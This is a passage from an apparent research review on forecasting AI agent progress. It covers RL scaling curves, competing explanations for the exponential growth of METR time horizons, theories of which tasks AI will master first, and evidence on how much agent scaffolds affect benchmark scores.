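R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_half is the compute needed to achieve half the possible gain, and s controls how steeply the rate rises. If s is 2, about what they found for their best training method, doubling the compute from C_half raises the share of the possible gain achieved from 50% to 80%. Another doubling raises it only to 94%.

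In their largest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued to 100,000. The results closely followed the forecast. The ceiling depended on the training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, while repeated runs varied by only about two points. Some methods that looked better early on had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared them only in short runs would choose the wrong one.

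Khatri and colleagues measured success mainly on mathematics problems held back from their training collection. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether forecasts also worked on other tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts worked well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning, which are closer to what agents do.

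They also compared the S-shaped formula with a simpler one in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. The two were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler formula, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped formula predicted. As with success curves for longer tasks, a good fit to past results wasn't enough to tell which formula to extrapolate.

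A model's gains in one subject can also come with losses elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Even within a subject, training usually raised a model's chance of success on a single attempt but often lowered the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on a puzzle called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, the single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

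Cheng and colleagues attribute these differences to a change in the strategies models choose. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in the Qwen model's answers fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after training on mathematics. Concentrating on fewer strategies helps when the favoured one works, but makes repeated attempts less useful when it doesn't. So a forecast of how reinforcement learning will improve an agent's first attempt can't be used to predict what the agent will achieve with many attempts.

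## Why has the length of tasks agents can do grown exponentially?

METR's time horizons have doubled every few months for years. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate them, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. Extending the trend requires a reason to expect it to continue, and the proposed reasons lead to different predictions about what would happen if developers could no longer increase their computing power so quickly.

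### Fewer subtasks out of reach

In May 2026, Oliver Sourbut argued that time horizons are mostly not about time. In his model, a task is a random draw of subtasks from a large pool, and tasks that take people longer differ mainly in having more subtasks. An agent can do most of the pool but cannot do a share q of it, even after retrying and fixing mistakes. It fails any task that includes one of these subtasks, so its chance of completing a task with n subtasks is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to one half when n is about 0.69/q.

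An agent that can't do 2% of subtasks has a 50% chance of completing a task with about 34 subtasks. Cutting that share to 1% raises the number of subtasks it can complete with the same chance to about 69. Exponential growth in the length of tasks agents can do therefore means that the share of subtasks they can't do has shrunk by the same proportion in each period.

The formula is the same as in Ord's constant failure rate model, but here failure depends on which subtasks a task contains, not on bad luck during the run. In its simplest form, the model implies that an agent always passes or always fails a given task. In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task usually have the same result, but not always. Sourbut accounts for the exceptions by supposing that agents complete some borderline subtasks only some of the time.

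His best guess is that the share shrinks because developers have used exponentially growing amounts of training data. If data grows by a constant factor each year while q falls by a constant factor, q must fall as a power of the amount of data. The quanta theory would imply this power law if subtasks depended on rare skills as text predictions do.

On this account, slower compute growth matters because developers now use compute to generate practice data. Sourbut suggests that this data may be growing about tenfold a year, but that its growth could soon fall to about fourfold, matching compute, and eventually to 1.5-fold, the rate at which hardware improves. If, for illustration, the horizon grows as the square root of the data, its doubling time would lengthen from 7 months to 12, and eventually to more than three years.

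Sourbut also expects practice in software and mathematics to transfer poorly to fields such as medical research or robotics. If he is right, each field's horizon should grow with the data developers collect for it. This is hard to test because a page of web text and a carefully chosen practice problem aren't equal amounts of data. His model also doesn't explain why agents do better when they reason for longer.

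### Fixing the most common errors first

A second explanation is that developers fix errors that occur every few minutes before errors that occur once a week. Each release removes the most common remaining errors, leaving a long tail of rarer ones.

Suppose each type of error is 10% rarer than the one before it, and an agent's horizon is inversely proportional to its total error rate. Fixing the seven most common types leaves 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the errors, so the horizon roughly doubles. Each remaining type is still 10% rarer than the one before it, so fixing seven more types in the next release doubles the horizon again.

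This result depends on how quickly the frequency of errors falls from one type to the next. If the kth type of error instead has a frequency proportional to 1/k², the total frequency of the errors left after fixing the first k types is roughly proportional to 1/k. Fixing ten types per release would then make horizons grow linearly, in the ratio 10, 20, 30 and so on. The proposal includes no count of real errors to show which pattern is right.

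In the exponential version, progress can speed up if each fix starts to eliminate more kinds of failure, or if developers fix failures faster. Reinforcement learning could have helped developers fix failures faster, since it can work on any failure that a computer can detect. The model doesn't include compute, so slower growth in compute would matter only if fixing failures takes a lot of it. Horizons could keep doubling through such a slowdown if engineers' time limits how fast failures are fixed, but not if the cost of reinforcement learning is the limit.

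### Steady scores on a logarithmic scale

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's assumptions. The post estimates horizons from each model's overall accuracy, without looking at which tasks it passed, and recovers the same trend.

A METR staff member replied under the post that the trend is exponential mainly because the times humans need for the tasks in METR's suite are spread roughly evenly over a logarithmic scale, and models' scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. The staff member said the S-shaped curve doesn't cause the trend, because a cruder fit also gives exponential growth. Another reader found a similar trend with a method that assumes no particular curve.

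A hypothetical suite has ten equal groups of tasks that take people 1 minute, 2 minutes, 4 minutes and so on, up to 512 minutes. Each time agents master another group, their score rises by ten percentage points and their horizon doubles. If scores rise by ten points a year, horizons double every year.

The spacing of the tasks can't fully explain the growth, though. If a tester gave the same agents tasks whose lengths were spaced evenly in hours, their horizons would still double every year, and their scores would accelerate until they neared the top of the suite. That leaves the question of why agents take about as long to master each doubling in task length as the last. Mistakes in the human times probably aren't the reason, since ErnestScribbler found that allowing for them barely changed the doubling time.

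Lewis argues that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so a steady gain in agents' ability looks like exponential growth in the length of tasks they can do. This doesn't explain why ability rises steadily. If it rises by a fixed amount with each doubling of compute, slower growth in compute would also slow growth in task length. Lewis's argument is compatible with several accounts of what drives progress, so it can't be used to forecast a slowdown without one of them.

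### Horizons that follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the link to compute explicit. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find. If compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency soon settles into growing at a fixed multiple, δ, of the same rate. Then

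growth rate of horizon = γ(1 + δ) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon would take twice as long to double.

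OpenAI's compute and the time horizons of its models grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. This is weak evidence of a causal link, because two quantities that both grow exponentially will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Moore's law and Wright's law were hard to separate for the same reason.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore also compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods barely changed. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute nearly triples the horizon. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. But most of these horizons were estimates from ordinary benchmark scores, and growth levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the test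 decisive.

They then used OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. One-month horizons would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% success, and seven years later than the simple trend implies at 80% success. The delays would be longer if returns to compute are diminishing, and there are hints of this in the largest models. One-week horizons would then arrive seven years later than the trend implies, instead of two.

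These forecasts assume that compute, not researchers, limits the improvement of algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AIs doing the research could make a much larger difference. The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more compute.

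### Why growth sped up after 2024

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Daniel Kokotajlo offered an explanation in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Developers began greatly expanding reinforcement learning in 2024, when it used only a small part of their training compute. They could increase it much faster than total compute, but only until it became most of the total. He therefore expected growth to return towards its long-run rate from about the end of 2025.

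If this explanation is right, horizons can temporarily grow faster than compute when developers find a better way to use it. Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule would then hold only over periods long enough to average out such changes.

The expected slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. By then, METR had judged that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with AI's contribution to research accounting for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

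Kokotajlo's explanation could still be right even though the slowdown hasn't appeared. Reinforcement learning may have contributed less just as AI research assistance began to contribute more, and we can't separate the two effects using horizons alone. Recent horizon estimates are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But if AI is now doing much of the research, Whitfill and colleagues' central assumption is in doubt, and slower compute growth might delay progress less than they calculated.

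### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project expects growth to become faster than exponential even if AI doesn't speed up research. Its main argument is that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Their time horizon will then be infinite, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. On this view, it would be strange if an agent that could reliably complete ten-year tasks needed four more doublings to manage 160-year ones.

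A related argument is that if AI systems gain skills at a constant rate, each doubling of the horizon should take less time than the last. Someone who can work well for an hour may lack many of the skills needed for a ten-hour project, such as planning and tracking what is finished. Going from one-year to ten-year projects probably requires fewer new skills.

Small changes in the doubling time have large effects. If the first doubling takes six months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take 39 months instead of 60. The horizon becomes infinite after five years, because 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … adds up to 60 months.

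The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that task length will grow faster than exponentially. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to exponential growth delays AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff by five years, to 2034. With a faster exponential, in which task length doubles about every four months, the date is 2030. In the project's usual version, each doubling requires a smaller increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) than the last, so slower compute growth would delay faster-than-exponential growth but not rule it out.

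Critics question whether matching people requires an infinite time horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer and harder, so even an AI as good as the best people might still fail more than half the time on long enough tasks. METR's estimates of how long tasks take people come from successful attempts, so they leave out the failures. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years proving Fermat's last theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, so calling it a seven-year task understates its difficulty.

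Even if the horizon does become infinite, capability does not have to jump. Suppose we rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat them. As the programs steadily improved, the rating would climb for years, then become infinite once they were unbeatable. The argument that the horizon will become infinite shows that human time eventually stops working as a measure of capability, but it gives no reason to expect useful abilities sooner.

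The skills argument does concern the pace of progress, but it assumes that the skills needed for long projects are no harder to learn than the others. These skills could take longer to learn if examples are scarce and each attempt uses a lot of compute. The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human work involves collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might need regular feedback from a manager or might work entirely alone, and METR has no tasks that would show which is true.

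The speed-up since 2024 could be the beginning of faster-than-exponential growth, but Kokotajlo himself leaned against that interpretation in December 2025. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, which the argument about infinite horizons doesn't explain.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

The Llama models are a useful test of Sourbut's account. Their developer trained the small, medium and large versions on the same text, yet the larger models had longer horizons, so the amount of data can't be the only driver. Sourbut could reply that larger models learn more from the same examples, and that horizons level off for the largest models, as we would expect if data was starting to limit them.

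Differences between kinds of work fit Sourbut's model better. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks in METR's original suite that took people between one and four hours, the range through which frontier models' horizons rose during 2025. Most tasks of about that length involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, which developers were already training their models to do. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolated trend, which also fits the model if messy research work offers less practice data. But removing the most common errors would produce the same differences if developers mainly fix the errors their own tests reveal.

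A slowdown in compute growth would be more informative, especially if it affected some developers before others. Growth in horizons should slow roughly in proportion if Whitfill and colleagues are right, but horizons could keep doubling if engineers' time or AI research is the main driver. OpenAI's projections put that slowdown around 2028, but Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much to build and to time people doing.

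## Can the nature of a task tell us when agents will master it?

Researchers can use the trend in time horizons to forecast the length of tasks agents will be able to do, but not which kinds of work they will master first. Some researchers think other features of a task determine the order. The main candidates are how long evolution has shaped the human skill involved, how much training data exists, and how easily someone can check the result.

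### Skills that evolution has polished

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years but abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000, so reasoning seems hard to us only because we are still bad at it.

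In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) turned this idea into a forecast. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, but storing the strengths of the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes. Genes therefore can't specify each connection, only the brain's general design and how it learns. Today's AI systems have at least as much computing power as a brain and far more data, so where people still do better, they probably have better learning algorithms. Erdil expects those algorithms to be best for skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival and reproduction.

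Such skills should also vary little between people. Erdil takes it as a sign that AI will master a task early if the best people are far better at it than the average person with the same training. He expected AI to automate abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, digital art and parts of senior management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

In his 2025 essay, Erdil used the brain to estimate what an AI would need for tasks that no current system can do. About 10¹⁵ operations per second should be enough to run a brain, so a billion seconds of learning, roughly a human life up to the age of 30, would take 10²⁴ operations. Developers already have that much computing power, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil estimates that the total computation needed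 to find one lies between what developers have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on the computation in all of evolution. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely and the total used grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the chance would be higher if developers made up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

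That calculation gives a rough date for human-level AI in general. To predict the order in which AI will master tasks, Erdil asks where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. Erdil also considers the resources needed to get a reward signal, the score used in training to measure whether a model's attempt was good.

Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for AI. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for one and easy for the other, and ignore the many that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving these out would create a negative correlation even if none existed across all tasks. AI's ability to recognise objects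 also improved dramatically around 2012, even though vision is an old skill.

### Practice needs a score

Jason Wei proposed a different rule in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argued that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify a solution. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task easy to verify:

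1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A tester can check many solutions at once.
4. The check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality, instead of only passing or failing them.

The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. If training takes 100,000 attempts, scoring them costs $1,000 with an automatic test at one cent each, but $10 million if each takes an hour of an expert's time at $100. Wei's example of a task that is easy to attempt but hard to check is inventing a diet, since finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

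Preparation can make a task easier to check, such as by writing an answer key for mathematics problems or a good set of tests for code. Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves the best. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, meets all five conditions. He predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

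Karpathy makes much the same argument in *Verifiability*. He says a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward. He expects creative and strategic work to lag, along with tasks that need context and common sense.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Neither Erdil nor Wei ranks every kind of work, so the table applies their criteria to some cases they don't discuss.

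| Work | Erdil's evolutionary account | Wei's five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Early, because the skill is recent and people differ greatly | Early, because computers can check answers and formal proofs |
| Software | Early, for the same reasons and because public code is plentiful | Early where tests cover what users need |
| Robot control | Late, because perception and movement are old skills | Early in simulation, later with real machines |
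| Research judgment | Fairly early, if developers can get enough data | Late, because experts disagree and results take time |
| Work with slow or disputed feedback, such as management | Early in parts, but short of data | Late |

Both accounts predict success in mathematics and software, so that success doesn't help us choose between them. Research judgment is a better test. But Erdil's approach also predicts slow progress there if a forecaster gives enough weight to the difficulty of obtaining reward signals, and it includes no rule for setting that weight.

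### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has progressed in mathematics as both accounts predicted. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that OpenAI wrote out its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

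*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written programs checked the steps. Few people could have judged an argument of this length by reading it.

Still, the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet all of Wei's conditions. A failed proof doesn't come with a score for how close it was, so developers couldn't have trained a model by rewarding steady progress on the problem itself. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim separates two situations that people call verifiable. In one, a computer can check answers to the problem we want to solve. In the other, developers can train a model on related problems with known answers. Training on related problems helps only if the skill transfers,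 and Sourbut expects little transfer from mathematics and software to medical research or robotics.

The proof also involved a lot of human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are less famous but better evidence of what AI can do without an expert choosing the direction.

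In the Riemann project, Alpöge's attempt at a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). A computer can check whether a proof is valid but not whether it helps anyone understand the result. The poor result fits Wei's account well, although any explanation of 17 million lines of code might be hard to read.

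Research judgment has lagged too. In November 2026, no model met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own staff's work, and METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Wei's conditions predict this more clearly than the evolutionary account does. But both organisations tested only a few kinds of research work, and Erdil had warned that research might be short of good data.

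### Time horizons in other fields

The time a task takes people is the other feature that might predict which tasks agents will master next. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Cheng examined how well it works outside METR's own tasks. They took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long the tasks take people, and fitted METR's success curve to published scores. For benchmarks with only an overall published score, they assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as it does on METR's tasks. They also compared the results with data on Tesla's self-driving software.

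Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from about 50 minutes to 200 or more, and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons for self-driving were doubling about every 20 months.

The computer-use result fits Wei's account badly. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, and the computer-use tasks are too. But on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, the best systems in 2025 scored only a little over 40%, according to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*. People scored about 73%. The benchmark's creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That seems to fit Moravec's paradox, but agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying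 text instead of looking at it.

Horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for mathematics and software, but were roughly two years behind. Wei's rule may therefore predict how fast AI improves at a task better than it predicts when AI will master the task. Slow progress in driving fits both accounts, since driving relies on old perceptual skills and practising on real roads is expensive.

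Video questions don't have a meaningful time horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that length matters so little because a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer. It also tested whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect of length, by running GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant parts of the video. The length of those parts had little or no effect on success. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long a person needs to answer the question, which might predict success better.

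The price of a job can also be a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

### Ratings from people who do the work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of work. They took tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, kept those where GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10% of the time, and had GPT-5 write short examples of them. Workers with experience in each occupation estimated how long an example would take and rated five answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. The data include 41 models, 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. About 60% of answers scored at least 7, which meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

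Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If models succeed at 60% of tasks of a given length, the predicted rate for tasks ten times as long is 53%. With the steeper slope that Mertens and colleagues give for METR's data, it would be 34%. In half of the 22 occupational groups, they found no reliable decline. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, so a task's length was a poor predictor of when models would master it.

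Errors in the workers' time estimates would make the slope look flatter, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. The format of the test may matter more. Each example was about 150 words long and contained all the necessary information, and models had to answer in at most 700 words. A job may take a person days because of the searching and meetings, but the test left out almost all of that. The results therefore apply to single answers, not to agents that have to keep a long project on track.

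The flat slope also makes time horizons misleading here. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, but on their curve a gain of about two percentage points in success rate doubles it. They prefer to track success rates directly. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

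Ease of checking doesn't explain the differences in success rates between occupations either. Legal work had the lowest rate, 49.8%, as Wei's account would suggest. But computing and mathematics scored 55.6%, about the same as management, while installation, maintenance and repair scored highest at 69.0%. The computing tasks were longer on average, but given how success fell with task length across the whole study, that explains only about four of the 13 points between computing and repair. The repair tasks covered written work, not fixing machines, so their high score isn't evidence against Moravec's paradox. Workers in different occupations may also have applied different standards.

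### Making the prediction before the result

The main weakness of these theories is that hardly anyone measures how checkable a task is, or how much data exists for it, before finding out whether AI can do it. Software now looks easy to check partly because engineers spent years writing tests, and those tests still miss things. Keles, a blogger whose work Wei recommends, points out that people also check software using their own judgment. Wei's rule covers only solvable tasks, so a defender could explain away any failure by saying that the task was impossible.

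Wei's evidence has the same problem that Narayanan found in Moravec's paradox. Wei notes that AI has solved most benchmarks and that most benchmarks are easy to check, but he also says that hard-to-check benchmarks have trouble becoming popular. We therefore have few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones.

A fair test would start with a random sample from a broad list of work, such as the Department of Labor's 18,786 tasks. People who hadn't seen any AI results would rate each task for the time and cost of checking the work, how far experts agree on what good work is, the amount of training data, the gap between average and excellent workers, and the perception and movement required. Researchers would publish these ratings with the order in which they expect agents to master the tasks, then test new agents every few months.

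The most informative tasks would be those for which the theories make different predictions. For example, sorting mixed objects by hand is easy to check but relies on old skills, while choosing which experiment to run is abstract but hard to check. When feedback is slow, researchers could tell whether the agent succeeded by using decisions whose outcomes became known only after the model's training ended, such as which of several drugs would pass a trial.

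The predictions should also beat simple forecasts based on how long tasks take humans and how often agents already succeed at them, since agents will probably first master the tasks they can almost do now. The researchers would also need to record how much developers spend on each kind of task, because companies may make fast progress on profitable work whether or not it is easy to check. Wei's rule would be wrong if agents didn't improve sooner on easily checked tasks than on others with similar starting scores, data and investment.

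## How much depends on the system around the model?

Most theories of agent performance focus on the model. Scaling laws have no term for the scaffold, and METR's chart gives each model one time horizon. Ge and colleagues' formula for coding agents includes the scaffold, but only as a single number that raises every model's ability by the same amount. These simplifications work only if scaffolds matter little or help every model about equally. That seems roughly true in tests of coding agents but badly wrong in tests on unfamiliar games.

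### Nineteen coding agents

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents built from 14 models and eight scaffolds, using runs that developers had submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Some scaffolds appeared with several models and some models in several scaffolds, so the paper could compare models within the same scaffold and scaffolds running the same model.

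In a scaffold called SWE-agent, the success rate ranged from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference of 51.5 percentage points. In another scaffold, OpenHands, the success rates of six models spanned 31.5 points. Changing the scaffold made less difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.4 points higher in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 3.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.5's scores in OpenHands and in a scaffold from the company Sonar were within a point of each other. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model matters most, and that scaffolds matter less with each generation of models.

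The model clearly mattered more than the scaffold for these agents, although the comparison favours models somewhat because it includes six models of very different strength and only two or three scaffolds.

The evidence that scaffolds are losing importance is much weaker. The 3.8-point gap leaves out a third scaffold, from EPAM, in which Claude 4 Sonnet scored 76.8%, about ten points more than in SWE-agent. Another model, Kimi K2, had scores 12 points apart in two scaffolds. The 19.4-point gap may be mostly due to a model upgrade. SWE-agent's entry dates from June 2024 and OpenHands' from that October, just after Anthropic released an improved model under the same name, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, the new version scored 49.0% on this benchmark, up from 33.4% for the old one. Starace's experiment, described in the first chapter, also showed no steady decline,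 since the most capable Claude model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

### Which tasks, and not only how many

Two agents with the same benchmark score can solve different tasks, so Mehtiyev and Assunção counted how often two agents both succeeded or both failed on a task. When the same model ran in two scaffolds, the outcomes matched on 71% of tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85–88% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 93% for Claude Opus 4.5. Different models in the same scaffold had matching outcomes on 47% to 88% of tasks.

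If this pattern holds, a developer can test a model in one scaffold and learn a good deal about which tasks it will solve in another. That is more useful for building a theory than knowing that the model's total scores in the two scaffolds are similar.

Part of the contrast comes from differences in the agents' overall scores, though. An agent that solves 15.1% of tasks and one that solves 66.6% can have the same result on at most 48.5% of them. Pairs with similar totals make a fairer comparison. The two models that agreed most often in OpenHands matched on 88% of tasks, at least as often as Claude 4 Sonnet's results matched across scaffolds. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so we don't know how often an agent would get the same result on a second attempt.

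Some failures seem to persist with all of these scaffolds. All 19 agents failed 12 tasks that required changing at most ten lines in a single file. Human reviewers expected each task to take less than an hour. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten of the 12 cases they misjudged where or how broadly to change the code, often treating a symptom instead of its cause.

### What the agent remembers between moves

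ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, gives nearly the opposite picture. According to ARC Prize's results table, in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Which model scores highest also depends on the setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
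|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(ARC Prize's table doesn't label the setup behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the score is far above its standard one.)

ARC Prize used the same two setups for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model whose scores appear in the first chapter. The standard setup keeps only the model's visible notes and gives every model the same minimal interface, so their scores are comparable. The adapted setup also keeps hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports scores from both setups.

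The difference was partly due to memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also deleted the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI stands to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model found a larger gain.

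Those tests also show why a score from a single scaffold isn't enough. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning switched off, although scores that close to the maximum leave little room for extra reasoning to help. A forecaster who had studied only the standard setup would have concluded that these games require a lot of reasoning.

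A scaffold can also supply a method for solving the problem. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues made models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4%. They reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which inflates the total, but a second try can't account for most of the 82-point gain.

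It is less clear how much of such a gain should be credited to the model. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings available to any customer but rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That rule is sensible for comparing models, but someone forecasting what agents will accomplish has to count specialised scaffolds too, because companies will build them wherever the work is valuable.

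Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open model on one graphics card. Its agents kept files across conversations, recording the rules they had confirmed, the guesses they had rejected and scripts they could reuse. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices working together rather than to any single component, which suggests that a scaffold may be hard to reduce to one or two numbers.

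I think the most likely reason scaffolds matter so much more in games than in coding is memory, but this is untested. A coding agent's progress is saved in the files it edits, and the agent can rerun the tests to check that progress. In an unfamiliar game, what the agent has learned about the rules may exist only in its reasoning. If so, a theory could ignore the scaffold when every agent being compared keeps the information the task requires, but not when an agent discards that information.

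### When more agents help

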